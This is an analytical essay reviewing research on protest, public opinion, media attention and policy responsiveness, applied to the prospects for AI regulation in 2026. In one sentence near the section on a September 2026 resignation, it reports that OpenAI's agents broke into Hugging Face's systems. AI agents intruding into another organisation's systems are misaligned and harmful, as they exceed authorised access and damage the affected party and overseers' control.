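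In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab polled the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The lab called this a clear positive radical flank effect. That claim is too strong, because a United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and someone who began following climate news that week could have become more aware of both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which encouraged respondents to compare them. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative.

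These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured support for different things. People can dislike the protesters, think better of a moderate group and keep the same view of the policy. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar split in an experiment with 511 people in Britain. Reading about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building lowered support for those activists, compared with reading about a peaceful rally, but raised concern about climate change and willingness to act on it.

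The main disagreement is over whether disruption harms the cause, as it did in most of Feinberg's experiments. Familiarity with the cause may explain some of this disagreement. Most British people had firm views on climate change before anyone blocked the M25, so they could judge the cause separately from the protesters. People have no such views on an unfamiliar cause, and the disruption may be the first thing they learn about it. Experiments also present a protest once, in neutral language, while the public hears about a real one for days from newspapers and friends.

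Few people have settled views on AI policy, and fewer could name a moderate organisation that works on it. Disruptive protests at AI companies are therefore riskier than the British polls suggest, and there is less of a moderate movement for a radical flank to help. Social Change Lab itself thought a radical flank was most likely to help in large movements where the public can easily tell the factions apart.

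Polls also don't measure what governments do. In 2023, the British Parliament passed the Public Order Act, which created new offences aimed at disruptive protesters. The same year, the Labour Party promised to issue no licences for new oil and gas fields, which was the main demand of Just Stop Oil, a group that most people disliked. Labour won the 2024 election, and the promise became government policy. Just Stop Oil declared that it had achieved its original demand and ended its street protests in 2025. The protests may have contributed little to the promise, since Labour had other reasons for making it.

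### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often cite political scientist Erica Chenoweth's rule that no government can withstand a campaign in which 3.5 percent of the population takes part. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan analysed 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, and made the figure famous in a 2013 talk.

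In 2020, Chenoweth reported two exceptions. A revolt against the Sultan of Brunei in 1962 failed with about 4 percent of the population taking part, and an uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed with more than 6 percent. Chenoweth also warned that the figure describes past campaigns and that reaching it does not guarantee success. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it.

Few campaigns have grown so large, so the rule rests on a small number of cases. Size may also be partly a result of success, because many people join a revolution only once the government looks likely to fall, as threshold models predict.

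Even if the 3.5 percent rule were reliable, it would be of little use for predicting whether protest leads to regulation. Every campaign in the original data aimed to topple a government, drive out an occupier or create a new state. Mass protest can achieve these aims by persuading soldiers, police and officials to stop obeying orders. AI regulation depends instead on legislators voting for a law and regulators enforcing it for years. A government can also respond to a demand for regulation with a weak law, whereas a ruler either leaves or stays. And in a democracy, 3.5 percent of the population can protest while a majority votes against their demands.

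Large protests over policy in Hong Kong have had very different results. In July 2003, an estimated half a million people, about 7 percent of the population, marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. In 2014, hundreds of thousands marched for free elections, and protesters then occupied parts of the city for months, but Beijing did not change its plan for choosing the city's leader. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law of its own.

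Much smaller protests can also have an effect. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. The Tea Party rallies of 2009 drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people, or less than 0.3 percent. Counties with a rally had an average of 815 participants. Those counties were spread across the country, so many members of Congress had a rally in their district. For a campaign that wants a law, rallies in many districts are probably a better target than a share of the national population.

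## Statistical studies of whether governments follow opinion

Most research on protest measures only its effects on votes or attitudes. To find out whether opinion affects laws, political scientists collect old survey questions about many specific policy changes, such as a higher minimum wage. They note what share of people favoured each change and check whether the government made it within a few years.

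These studies can measure responsiveness and congruence. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes, and studies often measure it by whether popular proposals pass more often than unpopular ones. Congruence is whether the policy in force is the one that a majority wants. A government can be responsive and still deny most majorities the change they want. For example, if it adopts 10 percent of the proposals that a fifth of people favour and 40 percent of those that four-fifths favour, opinion makes a large difference, but most proposals with large majorities behind them still fail.

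### Gilens and Page

The most famous study of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 proposals that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. It uses Gilens's earlier estimates of support for each proposal by income, treating people at the 50th percentile as average citizens and those at the 90th as the economic elite. It also scores how strongly 43 prominent interest groups favoured or opposed each proposal. The outcome is whether the proposed change took place within four years.

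Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with each influence while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

*outcome = a + b₁ × average citizens' support + b₂ × affluent support + b₃ × interest groups' position + error*

Each *b* is a coefficient, and a larger one means a stronger link with the outcome. Bashir (2015) reprints the results:

| | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
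|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that proposals average citizens liked passed more often, but that their support made almost no difference once the regression controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. In the model, a proposal's chance of adoption rose from 18 percent when a fifth of the affluent favoured it to 45 percent when four-fifths did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Several newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result.

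The three influences together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what decides whether a proposal is adopted. Business groups had a larger coefficient than mass-membership groups such as trade unions, but according to Bashir, this was because the data included more business groups, and the two kinds had roughly equal influence per group.

### Two groups that mostly agree

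It is hard to measure the separate influence of groups that usually want the same things. Suppose that most middle-income people and most affluent people agree on 90 of 100 proposals. Middle-income people would get their way 90 times under a government that always followed the affluent, 100 times under one that always followed middle-income people, and about 95 times under one that tossed a coin when the two groups disagreed. Only the ten disputed proposals can distinguish these governments. If the affluent won six of those ten, that would prove little, because coin tosses would give them six or more about 38 percent of the time.

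*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policy proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times. That difference of 11 over 22 years, or one every two years, could easily be due to chance.

But the middle more often wanted to leave things as they were, and the status quo usually wins in American politics. A fairer comparison is therefore how often each group got a change that it wanted and the other group did not want. The table combines the counts of Branham and colleagues with Bashir's. The figure in the first row is calculated from the others by subtraction.

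| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 978 | about 39% |
| Only the affluent | 107 | 37% |
| Only the middle | 78 | 26% |
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |

These rates support Gilens and Page more than the near-even split of victories does. Proposals that only the affluent favoured were adopted almost as often as those that both groups favoured, while proposals that only the middle favoured were adopted little more often than those that neither group favoured. However, the two middle rows contain few proposals, and some are repeats. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy. If all nine are among the 107, counting the agreement once would reduce 37 percent to 32 percent, and the gap between the affluent and the middle would no longer be statistically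 significant.

Of the proposals that the affluent got passed against the wishes of the middle class, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and eight as liberal, including wider access to an abortion pill. No conservative proposal passed that the middle class supported and the affluent opposed.

### The dispute over the regression

Bashir also criticized the regression itself. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a coefficient of 0.41, and reported that the method still estimated it as near zero more than 20 percent of the time. Gilens replied that two steps in the simulation produced this result. Bashir had kept only the artificial datasets that matched the real data in certain respects, about one in 20, and in these the influence of average citizens happened to look weak. Bashir had also converted the outcomes to yes or no in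 a way that shrank the coefficients. Without these two steps, estimates near zero appeared less than 1 percent of the time.

Gilens's reply about the simulation is convincing, but the regression has another weakness. Support among the middle and the affluent is almost perfectly correlated (0.94 out of a maximum of 1). Gilens and Page attributed part of this to errors shared by both groups' answers to the same survey, and reduced the correlation to 0.78 before estimating influence. Enns (2026) shows in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the results depend heavily on the size of this correction, which he thinks is almost certainly too large.

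Enns had earlier raised a different objection, that average citizens mostly get what they want even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, agreed that they often do, but distinguished getting one's way from having influence. People who win only because a more powerful group shares their view have no protection when that group changes its mind. He also argued that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this gap came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Both points can be true, because a group can lack influence without losing much by it as long as the more powerful group wants roughly the same things.

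In the 2026 article, Enns turned to another method that Gilens had used. To get round the overlap between groups, Gilens had looked only at the 723 proposals on which the support of poor and affluent people differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among these, affluent support predicted adoption and poor people's support did not. Enns argues that this selection can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. Four hypothetical proposals show how:

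| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Policies A and B have more support among the affluent than among the poor, while the reverse is true of C and D. Within each pair, the policy that more of the poor support has the better chance of being adopted. Yet across all four policies, the poor seem to have no influence, because the average chance of adoption is 30 percent whether 20, 40 or 60 percent of them are in favour.

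When Enns adjusted for which group supported a policy more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. The two groups could still have unequal influence. In the table, the chance of adoption also rises exactly in line with affluent support, so a government that ignored the poor completely could have produced the same numbers. When Enns simulated cases in which only one group had any influence, his corrected method still indicated that both did. He concludes that researchers cannot tell from the data whether policy follows the affluent, the poor or both.

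The data are more informative about the public as a whole because its views differ considerably from those of interest groups. With every influence on the same scale, Enns estimated a coefficient of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, though the difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. These estimates do not prove that opinion caused the policies, since politicians and campaigns also shape what people tell pollsters.

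In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?*, a published exchange with Enns, Gelman (2026) doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, because proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replied that this was an odd advantage, since it also held for proposals most of the affluent opposed. They agreed that the very rich probably have far more influence than anyone in these surveys. An American family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over 155,000 dollars in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The studies therefore contain no evidence about billionaires who fund super PACs.

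The dispute over who wins when income groups disagree matters less for AI regulation than its fame suggests, because most Americans of both parties want more regulation of AI. The bigger obstacle is that popular proposals often fail. According to Bashir, even when at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, they got it within four years only 47 percent of the time. When the same share of affluent Americans favoured a change, they got it 52 percent of the time.

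### States, salience and the choice of issues

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) found a similar shortfall in American state governments. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, they estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. National polls rarely include enough people from a small state, so they estimated the views of different kinds of people and weighted those estimates by how many of each kind lived in the state.

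States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have it. Yet policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. One reason is that conservative states tended to have more conservative policies than their voters wanted, and liberal states more liberal ones.

Policy matched the majority more often on salient issues, and also in states with professional legislatures, where members have more staff and time. The link with salience fits the idea that legislators follow the public more closely when they expect voters to notice. However, an issue can also become salient because politicians are already fighting over it, so the comparison does not prove that raising an issue's profile would bring policy closer to majority opinion.

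Paul Burstein's review of 30 studies (2003) found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases they tested. The effect was stronger on salient issues and remained substantial after researchers accounted for interest groups and political parties. But Burstein (2006) argued that such estimates were too high. Researchers need polls, and pollsters ask about issues that already interest the public, so the studies miss most of what legislatures do. When Burstein drew a random sample of proposals before the US Congress, he found no polls on many of them, and opinion appeared to matter less.

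The same bias probably affects all the figures above, including those of Gilens and Page. On AI policy, pollsters often ask whether the government should regulate AI, but hardly ever ask how much computing power should trigger a safety test or who should pay for an audit. If Burstein is right, public opinion affects those details least, though they can determine whether a law achieves anything.

### Evidence from Europe

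Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov (2019) did a comparable study of 20 policy issues in 31 European countries. They too found that a country was more likely to have a policy if more of its people supported it. The relationship is therefore not unique to American institutions, though this kind of comparison cannot show whether the opinion or the policy came first.

Studies have found results similar to Gilens's in countries where private money plays a smaller part in elections. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that the German parliament's decisions followed the preferences of better-off citizens much more closely than those of the poor. Wouter Schakel (2021) reported a similar pattern in the Netherlands. If these findings are right, campaign donations cannot fully explain unequal influence. Politicians may also favour the views of the well-off because most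 politicians are well-off graduates themselves. But Enns counts Schakel's study among those that rely on gaps between groups, so Simpson's paradox may have exaggerated the Dutch result as well.

### Demand that falls as policy supplies it

Comparing proposals one at a time leaves out how people react to what governments have already done. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his model, *R = P\* − P*, where *P\** is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is their demand for more. Governments respond to *R* by changing *P*, which changes *R*.

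Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the public wants AI regulation at 60 and the current level is 20, so its demand for more is 40. If a new law raises regulation to 50, demand falls to 10, although nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation they want. Most polls on AI ask whether there should be more regulation or less, so they measure this demand, *R*. The thermostatic model therefore predicts that if Congress passed a serious AI law, support for more regulation would fall among people who were satisfied with it, though opponents might call the fall a backlash.

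Stuart Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). In several areas, the public's demand for more spending fell after spending rose, and governments tended to raise spending after demand had grown. Both reactions were stronger in areas people cared about, such as defence and welfare. They were weaker where several levels of government shared responsibility, because people found it harder to see who had done what.

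The thermostat should be weaker for AI regulation in the United States because the issue ranks low among people's priorities and responsibility for it is split between the federal government and the 50 states. People may also have trouble telling how much regulation exists. A signing ceremony for a voluntary accord could satisfy some of them as much as a binding law would, at least for a while. The White House accord evidently did not satisfy most Americans, who still wanted more regulation in October 2026.

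### Politicians who misjudge their voters

Legislators can follow public opinion only if they know what it is. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate support in their districts for positions on issues such as gun control and abortion, and compared the answers with estimates based on large surveys. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans made larger errors, often of more than 20 percentage points.

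Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudge public opinion because of who contacts them. In the years before the surveys, Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact politicians, above all Republican legislators. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary who contacted whom, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that politicians misjudge opinion.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior aides about constituents' views on five issues, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Most aides underestimated support for these policies. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. About 100 aides took part, roughly a tenth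 of those invited, so they may not have been typical.

The bias also appears outside the United States. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland overestimated how right-wing their citizens were.

Legislators may not make the same error about AI, because regulating it divides the parties much less than gun control does. Still, the people a legislator meets to discuss AI are likely to include many well-off professionals, who put less weight on safety than the wider public does. A researcher could measure any error directly by asking legislators what share of their constituents want more regulation of AI.

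### Does correcting the error change votes?

One experiment suggests that learning what constituents think can change how legislators vote. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled constituents across New Mexico about a spending proposal that the state legislature would soon consider. They sent a random half of the 70 members of the lower house the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The issue was new and the vote was soon, so members had few other ways to know what their voters thought.

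In a larger trial, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators access to a website showing opinion in their districts on several well-known issues. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating their constituents' views afterwards. The two results are compatible if information works best when it is short, arrives just before a vote and concerns an issue on which the legislator has no fixed position. Several AI bills have raised issues of this kind, but many legislators have now taken a public position, so there may be fewer chances for such information to affect their votes.

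Legislators may also pay more attention to a constituent who calls than to a poll. In a study by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), an organisation arranged for constituents to phone randomly selected Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Besides conveying an opinion, a call shows that the caller cares enough to act and may remember the vote. The result fits the finding that governments follow opinion more closely on salient issues. It also suggests that a few motivated constituents can partly make up for low salience in the wider public, although opponents can organise calls too.

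### High concern and low salience

Public support improves a proposal's chances, but in Gilens and Page's data, about 60 percent of proposals that majorities of both middle-income and affluent Americans supported were still not adopted within four years. Low salience should lower the odds further for AI proposals, particularly technical provisions that no pollster has asked about. Slow progress on AI laws is therefore roughly normal for an American political issue, and does not by itself show that anything unusual is blocking what the public wants.

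Nobody seems to have published a study that matches AI policies with public opinion across many proposals. The American states have introduced many AI bills, which would give such a study plenty to compare. But opinion may explain little of why some states pass AI laws and others do not, because it leaned towards more regulation in all 50 in the Shorenstein Center's survey. A researcher would learn more by following each state over time to see whether its legislature acted more often after AI rose among voters' priorities. The legislative sessions of 2027 are a good test because the issue's salience rose in the autumn of 2026.

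## Studies of media attention

Governments follow public opinion more closely on salient issues, and few issues become salient without news coverage. Political scientists have two main accounts of how attention rises and fades. In the first, the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what it would have to give up to solve it, and loses interest. In the second, specialists run a policy quietly for years until a burst of attention overturns it.

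### From alarm to boredom

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to a domestic problem had little to do with how bad the problem was. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described a cycle of five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry, although conditions may already be at their worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who feel confident that the country can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would require and discover that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, usually as another issue is gaining attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began.

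The stages are the best-known part of the theory, as Gupta (2015) notes, but Downs also described which problems go through them. These problems hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting for long. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have yet suffered serious harm from it and more than half of Americans use it every week. It fits the third badly, because new models keep coming out and new accidents keep happening. Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, partly because pollution threatened nearly everyone and people could blame a few rich villains. Both reasons apply to AI. His theory therefore predicts a slow decline in interest, which should speed up if people come to think regulation would make chatbots worse or let China take the lead in AI.

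Institutions and programmes created during an attention cycle can outlast it. Downs pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running anti-poverty programmes after the public had lost interest in poverty. Congress replaced the office in 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, still exist.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this claim by counting 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the founding, merging or closing of agencies. In most policy areas, activity peaked in one decade, during or just after the height of public concern. Where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That average covers only a few policy areas, and their figures for housing, which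 peaked in the 1940s, show about as much activity before the peak as after. Reorganising an agency can also leave its policy unchanged. Still, the results suggest that a short burst of interest can matter for decades if it produces an organisation with staff and a budget.

### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones base their theory of policy change on the limits of government attention. Congress can debate only a few issues at a time, so communities of specialists handle the rest out of public view. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call a single interest's dominance of such a community a policy monopoly. A favourable image protects the monopoly, as an image of progress and expertise once protected nuclear power. Policy then changes little, even as pressure builds. If opponents change the issue's image, other committees, courts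 and state governments may get involved, and each one makes it easier for the next to join. Policy can then change quickly and substantially. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of stability and rapid change punctuated equilibrium.

Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy as one example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention later subsided. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot say which of the three measures drove the others, so the case does not prove that press coverage caused the law.

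Both theories imply that the present interest in AI will pass, but they differ on why and on how much will change as a result. In Downs's account, people turn away because they dislike the sacrifices a solution would require, and the problem remains largely unsolved. Baumgartner and Jones think that most major policy changes happen during such bursts of attention, and that new institutions then keep the changes in place after Congress turns to other issues. Polls could help decide between the two accounts for AI. If Downs is right, support for regulation should weaken along with interest as people learn what sacrifices it requires. Baumgartner and Jones's account allows support to stay at two-thirds of the public while AI drops down the list of priorities.

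Baumgartner and Jones observed that a burst of enthusiasm can create institutions that favour an industry, so greater attention to AI does not necessarily lead to stricter rules. Their theory is hard to refute because it is consistent with sudden change after either one enormous event or a series of small ones, and it does not predict when the change will happen.

Attention also meets more resistance as it approaches a final decision. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found this in the United States, Belgium and Denmark in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*. Introducing a bill is easy in all three countries, but changing a budget requires many people to agree, so budgets tend to stay nearly the same and then change sharply. This research would lead one to expect a year with hundreds of AI bills and no major law.

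### What happens when newspapers publish

Editors choose stories that people are already talking about, which makes it hard to tell whether news causes discussion. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White solved this problem by persuading American media outlets to let them randomise when stories appeared. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) reports 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, which followed the same steps:

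1. The researchers picked a policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. Between two and five outlets, most of them small, agreed on a subject within it and prepared articles.
2. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one of them.
3. The outlets published their articles in the chosen week and behaved as usual in the other.
4. The researchers compared how many Twitter posts discussed the whole policy area in each week.

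About three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts. The paper reports this as a 62.7 percent increase, but that figure divides a week of extra posts by the posts of one average day. Compared with the whole week's discussion, the increase was 10.4 percent. The effect was largest on the first day, had vanished by the sixth, and was similar among Democrats and Republicans. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position, though this could be because different people posted rather than because anyone changed their mind.

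The experiments by King and colleagues are the best causal evidence that news makes people speak in public, and the effect is impressive for such small outlets. But they measured only posts, so they cannot show whether any legislator noticed the posts or voted differently because of them. They also took place in quiet weeks, and none concerned AI. Wasow's research on the 1960s linked coverage of peaceful protest to debate in Congress, but without random assignment. Because the effect King and colleagues found lasts five days, campaigners would need a steady supply of stories to support a bill that takes a year to pass.

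### Coverage of AI and what people searched for

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from major English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch, and that journalists wrote more about AI's dangers. This coverage may help explain why public concern jumped in 2023, but it did not make AI a priority.

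Much of this coverage concerned dangers other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Harm to society was the most common, existential risk came fifth and environmental risk came last. Yet in Social Change Lab's trial, environmental damage was the harm that made British participants most willing to act. The news study predates most of the fight over data centres, so its ranking may be out of date. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether an outlet's politics affects how it covers AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasised different risks.

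Trippenbach and colleagues used worldwide data on Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025, which give a rough idea of what people wanted to know more about. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained very low. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November hardly affected them. A second, smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after the press reported the death of Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" finally rose at the same time.

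Searches for "AI suicide" had also risen after the deaths of a Belgian man, reported in 2023, and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, reported in October 2024, but searches for regulation did not visibly rise in either case. Raine had used ChatGPT, a far more familiar product, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI. That same week, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. Some of the people who searched for "AI regulation" may therefore have been following news of political action that officials had already taken.

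Google also reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a modest number can look like zero beside a very popular term. Someone frightened by the 2023 statement might have searched for ChatGPT or for a scientist who signed the statement. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation. The data are good evidence that the extinction warnings of 2023 did not make many people curious about regulation, but weak evidence about how many people found the warnings worrying.

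### The resignation of September 2026

A warning about extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that the thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* later put the figure at more than 170 million. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. View counts exaggerate the American audience, since one person can view a thread several times and many viewers live outside the United States, but probably few statements about AI have reached more people.

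William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. A documentary about AI risk released in March 2026 had less impact than its director expected, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*.

Several things may have helped Coxon. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon left before his shares vested, so he could not easily be accused of promoting his employer's stock. He could also point to real events. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging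 Face's systems, and in the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. One case is not enough to tell which of these mattered most. Baumgartner and Jones would say that a fairly small event released pressure that had been building, but that explanation would fit any resignation that succeeded.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had already introduced AI bills, told the newspaper that two worried parents had approached him at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. The resignation probably also helped AI rise among Americans' priorities that autumn, though an election campaign and disputes over data centres were under way at the same time.

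How long media attention lasts depends partly on events. The political scientist Danny Hayes wrote, in a post quoted by Washington Monthly, that coverage of mass shootings declines unless something new happens, and that journalists struggle to build a compelling story around consensus. There will probably be new AI incidents, but worry about AI crosses party lines, which makes a law easier to pass and less interesting as news. Nisbet (2006) adds that attention depends on where a debate takes place. Reporters cover hearings and elections but seldom cover meetings between auditors and company boards, so attention could fall if the White House accord moves the discussion of AI safety into such meetings.

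### Who is ready when attention arrives

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or reveals a danger of greater harm to it. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at about the same time. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation together came closer to meeting this definition than either did alone. The break-in was sudden and revealed a danger, but most participants in the August focus groups had never heard of it. The resignation harmed nobody, but voters and legislators learned of such incidents from it on the same day.

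Birkland found that a disaster changes policy mainly when organised groups use it. American hurricanes did enormous damage but led to little debate about new policy, because few groups had formed around the issue. Earthquakes led to more debate, because scientists and engineers had proposals for making buildings safer. The clearest success followed the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The House and Senate had argued for over a decade about a law on liability for spills, partly over whether it should override stricter state laws. Within 17 months of the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the states free to go further.

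In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to argue that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Occasionally all three come together and open a policy window, which soon closes. This leaves too little time to draft a good law from nothing, so the advantage goes to people who have spent years refining a proposal and can present it as the answer to the new problem.

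California's response to the chatbot suicides fits this pattern. A state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, after Setzer's death and months before the press reported Raine's. The bill, which Governor Newsom signed that October, requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. Public alarm may have helped the first bill become law, but it was not enough to get the stricter one enacted.

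Legislators also turned to existing proposals after Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the posts "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Bill, which he already supported. Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who disagree on most other issues, were each already working on AI legislation. The head of the campaign group PauseAI told supporters to drop everything, but he wanted a global treaty to pause advanced AI, and no government had one ready to sign. The House had just begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI called it unlikely that any AI law would pass before the new year.

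The AI companies were able to act sooner. The White House accord, which drew partly on their existing promises, followed later that month. The timing does not prove that the resignation led to the accord, but voluntary commitments need no vote in Congress, so companies can offer them before public attention fades. The next Congress will also have bills that some supporters of regulation dislike. Critics of one, the FRONTIER Act, say it would preempt state rules on AI, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. If that bill is the closest to ready when public alarm next rises, people demanding stricter rules could get a federal law that cancels some existing state rules.

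## Earlier movements against technologies

Histories of earlier campaigns can trace a demand over years, from the first petition to a law or a defeat, which few experiments can do. They can also mislead, because scholars mostly write about movements that grew large, and most public worries never produce a large movement.

### Communities that could have protested

Suppose a researcher studies ten famous movements, finds that each began with an obvious threat, and concludes that the threat was the cause. If 200 other places faced the same kind of threat and nobody organised, the threat explains very little. Social scientists call this error selection on the dependent variable, meaning the researcher chose cases by the outcome they wanted to explain.

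In *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) selected communities rather than movements, so their study included places where no movement formed. They studied 20 American communities where a large energy project had been proposed and its environmental risks required a formal federal review. Only one community produced an opposition movement, and it did not last long. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, counts 28 protests across the 20 communities, 24 of them in that one. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

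Twenty communities are too few to give a precise rate, and a count of protests misses people who object at a hearing or hire a lawyer, but the result is a useful correction to studies that include only cases of resistance. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) mapped 649 movements against energy projects and found that more than a quarter of the projects had ended, stopped or fallen behind schedule. Without a comparison group of unopposed projects, nobody can tell how many would have stalled anyway. If a fifth of unopposed projects also stalled for lack of money or permits, resistance would explain only a small part of that quarter.

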